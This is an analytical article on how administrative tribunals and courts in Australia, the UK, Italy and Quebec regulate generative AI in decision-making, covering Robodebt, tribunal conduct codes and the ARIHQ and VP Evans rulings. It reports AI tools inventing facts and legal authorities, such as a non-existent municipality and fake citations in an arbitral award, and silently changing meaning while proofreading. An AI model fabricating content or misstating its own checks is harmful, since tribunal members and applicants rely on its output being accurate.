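# Human accountability and AI in administrative tribunals: trials before rollout and what they require

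## What administrative tribunals do and where AI enters their work

An administrative tribunal hears challenges to official decisions about individuals or businesses, such as a refused visa, a cancelled benefit or a tax bill, and is independent of the government department that made the decision. Australia's largest is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. In the UK, separate tribunals for immigration, benefits, tax and other subjects do similar work, and most of the people who decide their cases have the title of judge. Tribunals are cheaper, faster and less formal than courts. Most applicants to the Australian tribunal have no lawyer, according to *Learning from merits review* (2024), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies.

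Tribunals in both countries are trying out AI, mostly generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. A mistake by such a tool matters more at some stages of a case than at others.

### One appeal, from the debt letter to the court

Suppose a café worker in Melbourne draws a benefit in the weeks when she gets few shifts. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, writes to say it overpaid her and wants A$3,000 back. The agency handled around 3.7 million claims in 2023–24, so its staff probably spent little time on hers. That figure comes from the *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* by the Administrative Review Council, an official body that monitors Australia's system of administrative law. To challenge the debt, she must first ask the agency to review its decision. An authorised review officer, an employee who had no part in the original decision,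 can change or replace it. No statute sets a deadline for these internal reviews, but the agency aims to finish 70% of them within 49 days.

If the officer confirms the debt, she applies to the tribunal. Registry staff check her form, ask for whatever is missing and decide how urgent the case is and who should hear it. This sorting is called triage, and software could propose a category or flag a gap in the papers. If she wrote in Vietnamese, a machine could translate. Her account of events may be long and out of order. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's president, said in a June 2026 speech that Australia's Federal Court is investigating AI tools that would turn what unrepresented people send in into a coherent chronological statement of their claims.

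The next step is to prepare the bundle, the indexed file of documents and evidence for the hearing. Hers would contain payslips, bank statements, letters and the agency's own notes. Kyrou notes that lawyers already use AI to prepare indexes, summaries and chronologies, and a tribunal could do the same with the whole file. Mistakes in this seemingly clerical work can give the person deciding the case a mistaken view of the facts before the hearing, for example if a summary leaves out the one payslip that shows a fortnight without shifts.

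That person is the tribunal member, who is legally the decision-maker. The first hearing is informal, and the applicant is usually the only party who takes part. The department joins only if it asks to or the tribunal requires it. AI can transcribe and translate speech, and Boughey (2026) points out in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this improves access and reduces the work of keeping records. But a one-word error, such as recording "I did not work in May" as "I did work in May", can change the debt.

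The member then decides which evidence to believe, what happened and how the law applies. A research tool could find the relevant sections and earlier rulings. It could also suggest how much weight a document deserves, or who should win. Afterwards the member writes reasons, which a tool could draft or check. Even checking carries some risk. Kyrou gives the example of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, whose proofreading suggestions may go beyond correcting typing errors and change the substance. Tribunal rules allow some of these uses and forbid others.

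In benefit cases, either side can ask the tribunal for a second review of the member's decision, this time with the department taking part and usually with a conference or mediation before any hearing. Either the first or the second decision can also go to the Federal Court, but only on a question of law.

### Merits review and judicial review

The tribunal carries out merits review, which means it decides the case afresh on its facts and law and can replace the original decision. The tribunal member may consider evidence that the official never had and must reach what Australian law calls the "correct or preferable" decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that "correct" applies where the law leaves one possible answer and "preferable" where it leaves several. In the café worker's case, the member can consider payslips she found last week and reduce the debt to A$400 or to nothing.

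A court has a narrower role than a tribunal. In judicial review, a judge checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available. This includes checking that the member applied the right legal test and that the applicant got a fair hearing. If the decision was unlawful, the court typically sends the case back for someone to decide again, and rarely settles the amount of the debt itself.

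A tribunal member does the official's job again, with something close to a judge's independence. Australia's first social security appeals tribunals, set up in 1975, had less independence because one of the three people on each panel was a departmental officer on secondment, and the panel could only make recommendations. Parliament gave the tribunals an independent membership and the power to make binding decisions in 1988, as the Administrative Review Council recounts.

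The division of labour matters for AI because a court that reviews lawfulness will usually leave findings of fact alone. If a faulty AI summary leads a member to a wrong finding, a judge may see nothing unlawful in it. Benefit claimants at least have the second review, but most of the tribunal's other work has a single tier, so the member's reading of the file will often be the last time anyone examines the facts in full.

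### What accountability requires

Accountability here means that a named person can be made to explain a decision, answer for it and have it corrected. The explanation comes mostly from written reasons. For someone to answer for the decision, an applicant, a senior colleague or a court must be able to question them. Correction requires a way to reach a person with the power to change the result. It also depends on the explanation, since an applicant who can't find out why she lost has little to take to a court. Sheehy and Ng's main worry about opaque systems, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, is that people cannot apply for review without discoverable reasons.

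A signature shows who issued a decision, but not that they did the reasoning. If a tool drafts the reasons in the café worker's case and the member skims and signs them, the member can read out the paragraph that prefers the tax record to the payslips, but can't explain why the payslips counted for less, having never weighed them. The member can accept blame, but can't answer questions about the reasoning beyond what the text says. A court would be in an even worse position, because it would test the written reasons for legal error and might find none, even though nobody had reasoned that way.

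### Robodebt

In the Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt, officials held the responsible posts but hardly anyone answered for the decisions. Under the scheme, which ran in several versions between 2015–16 and 2019, the then Department of Human Services used an automated system to find and recover supposed overpayments of benefits.

The system took a person's earnings for the whole year from tax office data, spread them evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, a debt could follow. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed a benefit and truthfully reported no income. Her annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

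The method would have worked for people on steady wages, but the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had them (Carney 2026, *Australian Social Services Scandals*). Terry Carney is a law professor who sat part-time on the tribunal for nearly forty years and ruled on these debts. He counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people and says the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million. The designers also meant to keep people away from staff, so they steered alleged debtors to a website. For a time, the department deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off the notices.

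Robodebt's software applied a bad rule that people had chosen, very quickly and to a great many cases. It did not learn or generate text, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Sheehy and Ng call Robodebt an AI system, but they use the term very broadly, and they class the matching of welfare data as a "deterministic" process, meaning it applies pre-programmed rules and gives a fixed output for a given input.

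When people appealed, tribunal members caught the error. Shorten, the minister for government services after a change of government, told Parliament that a later inquiry had counted 424 tribunal cases against averaging, and that Carney's first ruling was on 8 March 2017. Carney held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence", as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported from his testimony. In legal terms, the department had wrongly put the burden of proof on recipients, and its own evidence did not meet the standard of proof. Someone without technical knowledge can see this, but only by asking what the evidence shows about each fortnight.

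Yet the scheme went on for more than two years after that ruling. Each decision cancelled or reduced one person's debt, and the department treated it as applying only to that debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier. Carney said that during his long tenure it had commonly appealed quickly when a major government policy was at stake, but it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. An appeal would have made the cases public. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so claimants had no way of knowing that others had won.

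Nobody in the department was responsible for putting the rulings together. The Commission found no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or for taking significant ones to senior officers. The manager responsible for the appeals branch could not explain the most important decision in her field, a 2017 ruling that she told the inquiry she had not read, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said in her defence that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that her branch of 400 people could not read them all.

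Joe Tomlinson, a professor at the University of York, suggests in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice?* that AI could help to fill this gap by analysing the mass of appeal outcomes and showing departments which errors they keep making. That might have helped in 2017, although better analysis won't fix the problem when a department neither appeals nor complies. Australia's new tribunal must now publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy, but agencies may still not comply with rulings. In June 2026 the Administrative Review Council had to remind agencies, in its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions*, that they may appeal a ruling, seek a stay or pause other cases, but may not ignore it. One agency had said publicly that it would keep its existing practice, contrary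 to a court's reading of the law, until it won on appeal.

Robodebt is a limited guide to AI in tribunals because the automation was in the department, and the tribunal did its job properly. But it did so because its members did not accept the department's figure without question. If they had relied on a machine summary of the department's file that reported "income of A$1,000 per fortnight" as a fact, some of them might well have failed to question it.

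### Speed, and whose decision it is

Tribunals have strong reasons to want help. In Australia, the median benefit case took 9 weeks at first review in 2020–21 and 15 weeks in 2023–24, even though the number of new cases had fallen by a third. The old tribunal attributed the slowdown partly to the loss of experienced members. Nearly 60,000 visa and citizenship cases were waiting in May 2024, and the median time for these cases was 127 weeks. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that UK tribunals hearing administrative appeals have record backlogs, and they ask whether the public's use of AI partly explains rising caseloads. Boughey says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have drastically increased the workload of many courts and tribunals. Kyrou describes members having to check whether the cases a party cites exist, which is part of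 that work.

The Australian tribunal's founding Act requires it to resolve applications as quickly "as a proper consideration of the matters before the Tribunal permits". Kyrou holds that this consideration must be a person's own. In his view, decisions and reasons must be entirely those of an independent and impartial decision-maker, and a member who shared that function with an AI application would break the oath of office. His tribunal therefore tests possible uses among its staff before any wider release, to avoid "inappropriate reliance" and keep judgement with humans. The difficulty is that members make up their minds while reading long bundles and writing reasons, which are probably the slowest parts of their work.

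## Which uses of AI tribunal rules allow and which they forbid

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has had rules for its members' use of generative AI since the month it opened. The rules are in Part 9 of its *Code of Conduct for Non-Judicial Members* (2024), which binds every member who is not also a judge. Under paragraph 9.1, a member must not use generative AI to get guidance on the outcome of a case, to produce any part of the reasons, or to get "any form of feedback or assistance" on reasons the member has already written. Paragraph 9.2 forbids members to enter any tribunal information into a generative AI application, including case data, emails and system errors. Members may use generative AI for general research, but paragraph 9.3 requires them to verify that its output is accurate before relying on it.

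Paragraph 9.2 forbids many uses that paragraph 9.1 would permit. It makes no exception for secure tools, and the code's definition of generative AI explicitly includes Google Translate. If the café worker sends in a letter in Vietnamese, the member can't paste it into Google Translate to get the gist, even though translating it isn't deciding the case. The member also can't upload the bundle and ask for an index. The member can still use AI only for questions that don't mention a case, such as how courts have interpreted a section of social security law.

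The Governor-General may end a member's appointment for a serious breach, on the Attorney-General's recommendation. Repeated breaches can count as serious. For lesser breaches, the president can reprimand or counsel the member.

Parties have much more freedom than members. The Administrative Review Tribunal's (2026) practice direction of August 2026 lets parties and their lawyers use generative AI as long as they check the output against its sources and remain responsible for it. They may not rely on the tool alone to check its own work. One of the direction's model disclosures is for a chronology that an AI tool prepared and a named person checked. So the department's lawyer could give the member an AI-made chronology of the café worker's earnings, but the member could not use AI to make one. Neither the code nor the direction clearly covers a summary that registry staff make with AI and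 pass to the member, because the code binds members and the direction excludes internal administration.

### "Supportive use" without a definition

Judges in Australia and New Zealand have a looser rule. The Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand's *Guide to Judicial Conduct* (2026) deals with AI in five sentences. Judges must not use generative AI for "judicial decision-making", but the ban does not cover "supportive uses of AI". The Guide does not define supportive use or give examples. It tells judges to follow their own jurisdiction's guidance and to encourage their staff to talk to them about how staff use AI.

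Kyrou thinks the Guide's ban should extend to tribunal members, and he regards his tribunal's code as consistent with it. It is, but almost any local rule would be, because the ban's main exception is undefined. Guidelines that the Chief Justice of New South Wales issued in November 2024 forbid judges to use generative AI even for editing or proofing judgments, and the state's administrative tribunal, NCAT (2025), based its own guidelines on them. The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines, issued in May 2026, list proofreading as a permissible supportive use. Judges in the two states can therefore follow opposite rules on proofreading and still comply with the Guide.

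The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of its October 2025 report on AI in the state's courts and main tribunal, gives more detail on where support ends. Everyone the Commission consulted wanted a ban on AI for judicial decision-making. The Commission recommended that guidelines include this ban and make clear that it does not cover supportive uses. Its suggested wording allows judges to use AI to support their work but requires them to continue to "turn their minds to the evidence and submissions", so whether a use is allowed depends on what the judge does, whichever task the tool performs.

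The Commission advised against listing approved uses, because a list would soon be out of date. It also found that lists in other countries differ, for instance on whether judges should use AI for legal research. But it gave examples of how it understood its own proposal, counting case searches, grammar corrections, chronologies and summaries as supportive uses. It urged caution with translation and tools that restructure a text. Its proposed ban would cover tools that predict or evaluate, and AI "assistants" that check and comment on drafts.

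The Supreme Court of Victoria adopted the ban but also listed permitted uses. Besides proofreading, its judges may use AI to organise, find and summarise case materials, prepare chronologies and help with legal research. For case work they must use tools the court has approved, and using AI does not replace reading or listening to the evidence. The list will probably become outdated, as the Commission feared, but a judge can find out from it whether she may use AI to summarise a file, which she cannot find out from the Guide.

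### The UK and Italian rules

In the UK, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers tribunal judges as well as court judges. It has no counterpart to paragraph 9.1. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name and "must always read the underlying documents". It lists tasks such as summarising long texts and writing emails as "potentially useful", but does not recommend using AI for legal research or legal analysis.

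The UK guidance is nearly the reverse of the Australian code, under which a member may use AI for research but not to summarise a file. The UK guidance focuses mostly on accuracy. A judge can check a summary against the documents, but she may not notice when a chatbot misstates law she does not know. Chatbots also often draw on American or outdated law. The Australian code gives more weight to confidentiality, and a general legal question discloses nothing about a party.

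UK judges must not put private information into public chatbots, but every judge in England and Wales now has a secure version of Copilot, according to a speech by Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI (*Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

Italy has gone furthest in writing down what judges may do. Its justice ministry began a trial of Copilot in courts and prosecutors' offices in January 2026. In July the council that governs Italian judges and prosecutors extended the permitted uses from seven to twelve, in the Consiglio superiore della magistratura's *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale nell’amministrazione della giustizia* (2026). The first seven include legal research, translation and revision of language and style. With the five new ones, judges may have Copilot do the following:

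- sort case documents by type and function
- analyse the parties' documents to work out their positions
- summarise case documents for classification and archiving
- compare the parties' positions to identify what the judge must decide and what someone must prove
- help to complete standard forms, such as European arrest warrants

The council describes this list as illustrative. It requires judges who use AI with case documents to work inside the ministry's own protected system, have training, and check every output before using it. They may not let AI formulate the ruling, draft the decision or evaluate the evidence on its own.

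The council allowed all this after seeing Copilot make things up. In one test, staff told the tool to use only the real estate lists they had supplied, but it added a municipality that doesn't exist, without any indication that this might be wrong. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* (2026) also cited this example when it reported that the council had approved the resolution. The council concluded that standard Copilot is inadequate for long-term use in courts and asked for a tool designed for judicial work. In the meantime, it relies on the judge to catch errors. Someone who knows the region would probably notice an invented town, but a plausible wrong figure for one fortnight's pay is much harder to spot.

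### Five tasks near the line

The table applies the four more detailed sets of rules to five tasks. The Guide has no column because it leaves all five to local guidance. The Victorian column gives the Commission's view of what its proposed ban would cover.

| Task | Administrative Review Tribunal | Victorian Law Reform Commission | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Consiglio superiore della magistratura |
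|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a decision | Forbids | Would allow | No mention | Allows revision of language and style |
| Summarising a bundle | Forbids, as case data must stay out of AI tools | Would allow | Potentially useful, but judges must read the documents | Allows for classification and archiving |
| Listing disputed issues | Forbids, for the same reason | No mention | No mention, but advises against legal analysis | Allows |
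| Filling in a decision template | Forbids | Would allow insertion of standard text | No mention | Allows for standard forms, but AI may not draft decisions |
| Checking a draft for gaps or contradictions | Forbids | Would forbid | No mention | No mention |

**Proofreading** can change what a decision means, though it looks like the most harmless use. Suppose the member writes "I am not satisfied that the applicant told the agency about her second job", and a tool shortens this to "The applicant did not tell the agency about her second job". The new sentence reads better, but it turns a gap in the evidence into a finding against her. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which would allow grammar corrections, warns that a tool which rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. A human assistant could make the same mistake, and the Canadian Judicial Council accepts that judges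 may have an assistant proofread their drafts. In practice, the risk depends on whether the member sees and accepts each change separately, because a member is likely to check a list of twelve corrections more carefully than a rewritten page.

In September 2025 a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals among other cases, wrote in a published decision that he had used Copilot to **summarise the parties' documents**. He was the first judge in England and Wales to confirm such use in a reported decision, according to Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that he treated the summaries only as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate.

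That follows the UK guidance, but it also shows that a judge can properly save little time this way. A summary saves the most time when a judge reads it instead of the file, which the guidance forbids. A judge who reads everything still gets an overview of the file and a quick way to find a document again. However, a member who reads the summary first may overlook whatever it left out.

**Listing disputed issues** is more than clerical work, because the wording of an issue can settle who has to prove what. A tool that reads the department's letter might list "whether the applicant has shown that she earned nothing in May". A better wording is "whether the department's evidence shows that she earned something in May". The first version repeats the Robodebt error of putting the burden of proof on the recipient.

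Italian judges may use Copilot for this task by having it compare the parties' positions. That suits a first hearing in a benefit case less well, because usually neither a lawyer nor the department takes part. The point that wins the case may be one that nobody has raised, which a comparison of what the two sides wrote would miss, but the member must still reach the correct or preferable decision.

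**Filling in a decision template** with an AI tool can mean copying in details such as the applicant's name and the date of the debt letter, which adds no reasoning. It can also mean choosing between "had a reasonable excuse" and "had no reasonable excuse", which is making a finding. The Australian code forbids both uses, because even a name is party data. Members of the Australian tribunal may already use standard paragraphs that the president or a senior colleague has authorised, for example to summarise a statute, and they needn't attribute them. The Italian council allows AI help with standard forms, provided the judge supervises and completes them.

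**Checking a draft for gaps or contradictions** produces the sharpest disagreement. An Australian tribunal member who uses AI for this breaches the code, and the Victorian Commission would also consider it unacceptable. But Birss told the City of London Law Society that once he has finished writing a judgment, he asks the secure Copilot to identify internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with what it finds, but he has clarified wording in his drafts as a result. Sargeant reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has also named refining judgments as a promising use of AI.

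Not all Australian judges oppose using AI on drafts. Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of the High Court, planned a 2025 pilot of closed AI programs for editing judgments. According to the Victorian Commission, he stressed that the programs were meant to improve the text, not generate it.

### Why Australia draws the line so early

Kyrou makes the main argument for a strict rule, which is that the oath of office requires members to decide cases themselves. That argument holds however good the software becomes. Gageler has said that a language model could already produce what looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment, and that within two years its predictions might rival an individual judge's. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, would not consider that enough, because how a decision is made matters as much as its content. Having to write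 reasons makes a judge think the case through, and a judge who receives finished reasons can skip that.

Confidentiality also supports the ban on entering case data. Tribunal files contain medical histories, bank records and accounts of persecution, and Kyrou sees serious privacy risks in using AI in decision-making. His argument is strongest against public chatbots, but some courts have more secure tools. The Italian ministry obtained assurances that Copilot data would stay in Italy and that Microsoft would not train its models on court data, and English judges have their own secure system. Where such protections exist, a blanket ban needs another justification.

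Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, fears that people who rely on technology will become worse at resolving disputes. Kyrou adds that the risk is greatest for new judges who use AI before their own skills mature. This is plausible, but Sargeant found that nobody had tested such concerns in the UK justice system.

A strict rule is also easy to understand, because a member who may not ask AI for feedback at all doesn't have to work out which requests are safe. It is harder to obey, since ordinary office software increasingly has AI built in, and Kyrou admits that members can't be entirely sure they aren't using it by accident. He knows of no case in which anyone has criticised an Australian judge or tribunal member for using AI in decision-making. That may mean the rules work, or that outsiders can't see what members do on their computers.

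### What a ban on checking can cost

Suppose the member in the café worker's case finds in paragraph 14 that she earned nothing in the second half of May, but the calculation at the end of the decision still counts A$400 for that fortnight, left over from an earlier draft. The member has read the text five times and no longer sees the mistake. A tool that compared the two passages could flag it, and the member could check the payslips and correct the sum. Under the ban, the decision may go out with the wrong debt.

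It seems the tool would have had no part in the decision here, because the member heard the evidence, made the finding and settled the conflict from the payslips. If inappropriate reliance means letting an outcome or its reasons rest on AI output that the decision-maker has not independently assessed, this isn't an example of it. Birss insists on the same division of responsibility. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, he says AI can check a judgment in seconds, but calls it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame the AI for a false citation.

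Representatives of the Supreme Court of Victoria told the Law Reform Commission that a court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct errors in them. Tribunal decisions have less of this protection, especially outside benefit cases, where most applicants have no second review. It therefore matters more to catch errors before a tribunal's decision goes out. Part 9 of the code does not forbid having a colleague read the draft instead, but that takes another member's time in a tribunal that already has long queues.

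Defenders of the ban can answer that asking the tool one question leads to asking it another. To answer "Do any two passages contradict each other?", the tool compares a text with itself. To answer "What have I left out?", it needs some view of what matters in the case, and to answer "Is my reasoning convincing?", it has to give an opinion on the outcome. Members type all three questions into the same box, and a tired member might easily type the third after the first.

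A check that finds no errors can also mislead. The tribunal's own practice direction warns parties that generative AI may confirm that information is accurate when it isn't. Members would be open to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, and might read a draft less carefully once a tool had passed it. There is also little evidence yet that the checks work. Birss calls Copilot "remarkably effective" at finding inconsistencies, but he doesn't report how many it found, how many it missed or how often it raised false alarms.

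These objections apply more to open-ended feedback than to a search for contradictions. A tribunal could allow only the search, after the member has written full reasons, in a secure tool that quotes the conflicting passages and proposes no new wording. It would still forbid members from asking the tool to find gaps, since that would let the tool judge what the case is about. To allow the search, the Australian tribunal would have to change both paragraph 9.1, which bans any feedback on written reasons, and paragraph 9.2, because a draft decision contains a lot of party data.

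## When reliance on AI makes a decision unlawful

A member who breaks the Australian tribunal's code of conduct by asking a chatbot for help may face a reprimand, but the reprimand doesn't settle whether the café worker still owes the debt. A court would need a legal ground to overturn the decision, and few courts have yet had to find one in a case where a person decided with help from AI. The rules they can apply are mostly older ones, made for decision-makers who relied too much on clerks, committees or fixed policies.

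The most direct ruling so far is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in which the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an arbitrator's award after concluding that he had handed part of his job to AI. Five older rules could each lead to a similar result for a tribunal decision, but each requires different proof.

### Five rules for human decisions

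**Unlawful delegation** means handing a power to someone or something that the law does not authorise to exercise it. A court looks at whom the statute names and whether it expressly or implicitly allows anyone else to do the work. Decision-makers can get help without delegating. The Superior Court of Quebec accepted that they may use research assistants, clerks and translators and consult colleagues, provided they keep responsibility for the decision. A member would be delegating if they asked Copilot whether the café worker should repay and adopted the answer, but not if they used it to find the relevant section of the Act.

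**Whoever decides must hear the case.** This rule follows from the right to a hearing, because telling your side to one person is of little use if another decides. The test is whether the person who decided received and considered the party's evidence and arguments. Suppose the café worker explains to the tribunal member that a payment in May was for shifts in April. If the member then decides from an AI summary that omits this, the member has not considered the worker's explanation, even though the worker gave it to the right person.

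**Fettering of discretion** means applying a fixed rule or policy where the law requires a judgement on the particular case. A tribunal may have a policy, but the member must be genuinely willing to depart from it when the facts justify it. The rule against fettering applies only where the law leaves a choice, for example over whether to waive part of a debt because of hardship. A member who always followed a tool's recommendation on hardship would probably breach it, even after reading every file. The Quebec judge worried that programmed logic is too rigid for discretionary decisions. That concern fits Robodebt's software better than a language model, whose answers vary with the wording of the question. With a language model, the rigidity would come from a member who never disagreed with it.

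**Judges have a duty to give their own reasons.** The UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, recently held in *Medpro* that it must be clear from a fair reading that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". The First-tier Tribunal quoted this test in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Quebec's Court of Appeal has explained that writing reasons matters because judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

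**The duty to make sufficient inquiry**, from the 1976 English case *Tameside*, requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* applies this duty to councils that use AI, and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were.

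### ARIHQ: an award with no real authorities

Centre de Santé Osman provided residential care for adults under contracts with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but no residents. The authority refused to pay in 2021. Under the agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but ARIHQ did not do so until August 2024. The two sides chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late.

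ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to set the award aside, arguing that a contract may not shorten the three years Quebec law allows for bringing a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment in Quebec. The Court of Appeal had also upheld a similar notice deadline, so the arbitrator's conclusion may have been right, or at least defensible.

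His reasons, however, rested on five references that did not exist:

- an article that nobody could find, attributed to a real-sounding bar association publication
- three court judgments, whose reference numbers all led to unrelated cases
- an arbitral award that SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed did not exist

The fake award supposedly upheld a 30-day deadline set by contract. A real decision with a similar number also involved a 30-day deadline, but it was set by Quebec's Labour Code. The five references were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning. Any others appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

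The health authority objected that no expert had testified that he used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court only needs proof that something is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Sheehan inferred the use of AI because the reference numbers led elsewhere, which anyone could check by looking them up.

The law did not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, so Sheehan then had to explain why it broke the arbitration procedure. He reasoned that the parties had chosen a particular person and could expect that person to decide. They could also expect reasons, because writing them exposes weak thinking. Arbitrators must keep deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan also cited public confidence in arbitration. From this he derived a ban on delegating the writing of the award. He held that an arbitrator who relied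 entirely on invented authorities had delegated his power and given up checking the result.

The last step is the weakest. The arbitrator could have decided that the claim was late, then asked a chatbot for cases to support his view. That would be careless, but much of the decision would still be his own. The judgment does not discuss this possibility. One can answer on Sheehan's behalf that the invented cases were the whole legal basis of the award, so an arbitrator who hadn't looked them up had not tested his view against the law.

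Sheehan also had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to annul the award, since a trivial irregularity would not be. He found that the breach had probably affected the result, because a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. This is a little hard to reconcile with his finding that genuine case law supported such deadlines. But another arbitrator had reportedly decided the same issue differently, so the outcome was not certain. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

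### What the court left open

Sheehan wrote that his ruling does not invalidate every award with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting. An award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He also left open what should happen on appeal or judicial review, where a court might uphold a decision despite the breach if it contains no error or is reasonable.

Commentators read the ruling differently. Sara Blake, who wrote a textbook on Canadian administrative law, takes it as a rule for decision-makers in general. Blake (2026), *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, explains that courts had already forbidden them to delegate the writing of reasons to a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff, and that this court added AI to the list. She accepts that the court left the use of AI in insignificant parts of the reasons to later cases. Wolters Kluwer's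 *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award, but does not interpret it as a blanket ban. On that reading, the award could have survived if the arbitrator had verified that the authorities were real.

Blake's advice is safer for decision-makers, but her headline is stricter than the judgment, which permits some help with drafting. Wolters Kluwer's reading relies too heavily on verification. If a chatbot had written the whole analysis and the arbitrator had only checked that each case existed, the citations would be sound, but he would still not have done the reasoning the parties chose him to do.

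### From private arbitration to tribunals

ARIHQ concerned private arbitration, and part of its reasoning does not apply to a tribunal. The café worker doesn't choose the member who hears her case. Parliament creates the power to decide it, and the tribunal assigns a member to use that power. The objection to delegation is therefore probably stronger in a tribunal. Two companies might agree to let their arbitrator use AI for drafting, but an applicant and a tribunal member can't change an Act by agreement.

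The law firm BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) treats the ruling as guidance for arbitral awards "and, by extension, judicial decisions". Sheehan's sources support this reading. He relied on two Supreme Court of Canada cases, one about reasons in immigration decisions and one about bodies that exercise statutory powers. He also cited the Canadian Judicial Council, which forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable. Courts in Australia and the UK don't have to follow him, but they could easily adopt this part of his reasoning.

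Sheehan's remedy is less likely to apply to tribunal decisions. A Quebec court cannot re-examine the merits of an arbitral award, so he had to show a breach of procedure. A court that reviews a tribunal can usually correct an error of law directly. If the member cites an invented case for a rule that doesn't exist, the café worker can challenge the rule without proving who or what invented the case. If the case is invented but the rule is real, her challenge is harder, because the court may see no reason to overturn a correct result.

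Sheehan's concern about confidentiality also applies to some tools more than others. He wrote that information entered into an AI tool becomes part of its database and may reach other users. That can be a serious problem with some public chatbots, but the Copilot system UK judges use is meant to keep their data private.

Two decisions of Canada's Federal Court offer a closer comparison with tribunals. The applicants complained that immigration officers used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays application data on one screen. The court dismissed both cases because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions. Sheehan distinguished both cases from his own for that reason. They don't settle much about AI, since the immigration department says Chinook has no AI or decision-making algorithms. But they suggest that a department can defend its use of software with evidence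 that a person made the decision.

### A tax judge who described his use of AI

In *VP Evans*, the judge, Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, supplied such evidence himself. On 22 August 2025 he decided which documents the UK tax authority, HMRC, had to hand over in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He had Copilot summarise the parties' documents and then checked the summaries. At the end of the decision he wrote that he had not used it for legal research, and that he had weighed the arguments and worded the order entirely himself.

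McNall explained that this case suited the tool because both sides had agreed to a decision without a hearing and had made all their arguments in writing. He had also heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The café worker's case differs in each of these respects, because its outcome may depend on whether the member believes her account of one fortnight.

The *Irish Legal News* headline *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* makes McNall's use of AI sound broader than his own account does. The decision also gives reasons to believe him. HMRC had disclosed 417 documents, but the taxpayers held eight from 2002 that were missing from its list. McNall set out five possible explanations for some later missing letters and called one inherently implausible. He ordered a new search but refused access to HMRC's internal discussions and its correspondence with foreign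 tax authorities, an outcome that neither side had proposed.

The reasoning here visibly responds to the particular dispute, as the *Medpro* test requires. But the test is applied to the text, and a capable language model can also list five explanations and find a middle course. The distinction between *VP Evans* and ARIHQ therefore rests partly on McNall's word that he did the evaluating. He volunteered this, noting that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work. His remarks also have limited legal weight because they explain what he did and don't resolve a dispute about whether he was allowed to do it.

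### "Meaningful human involvement"

UK data protection law also has a test for how much a person must contribute to a decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

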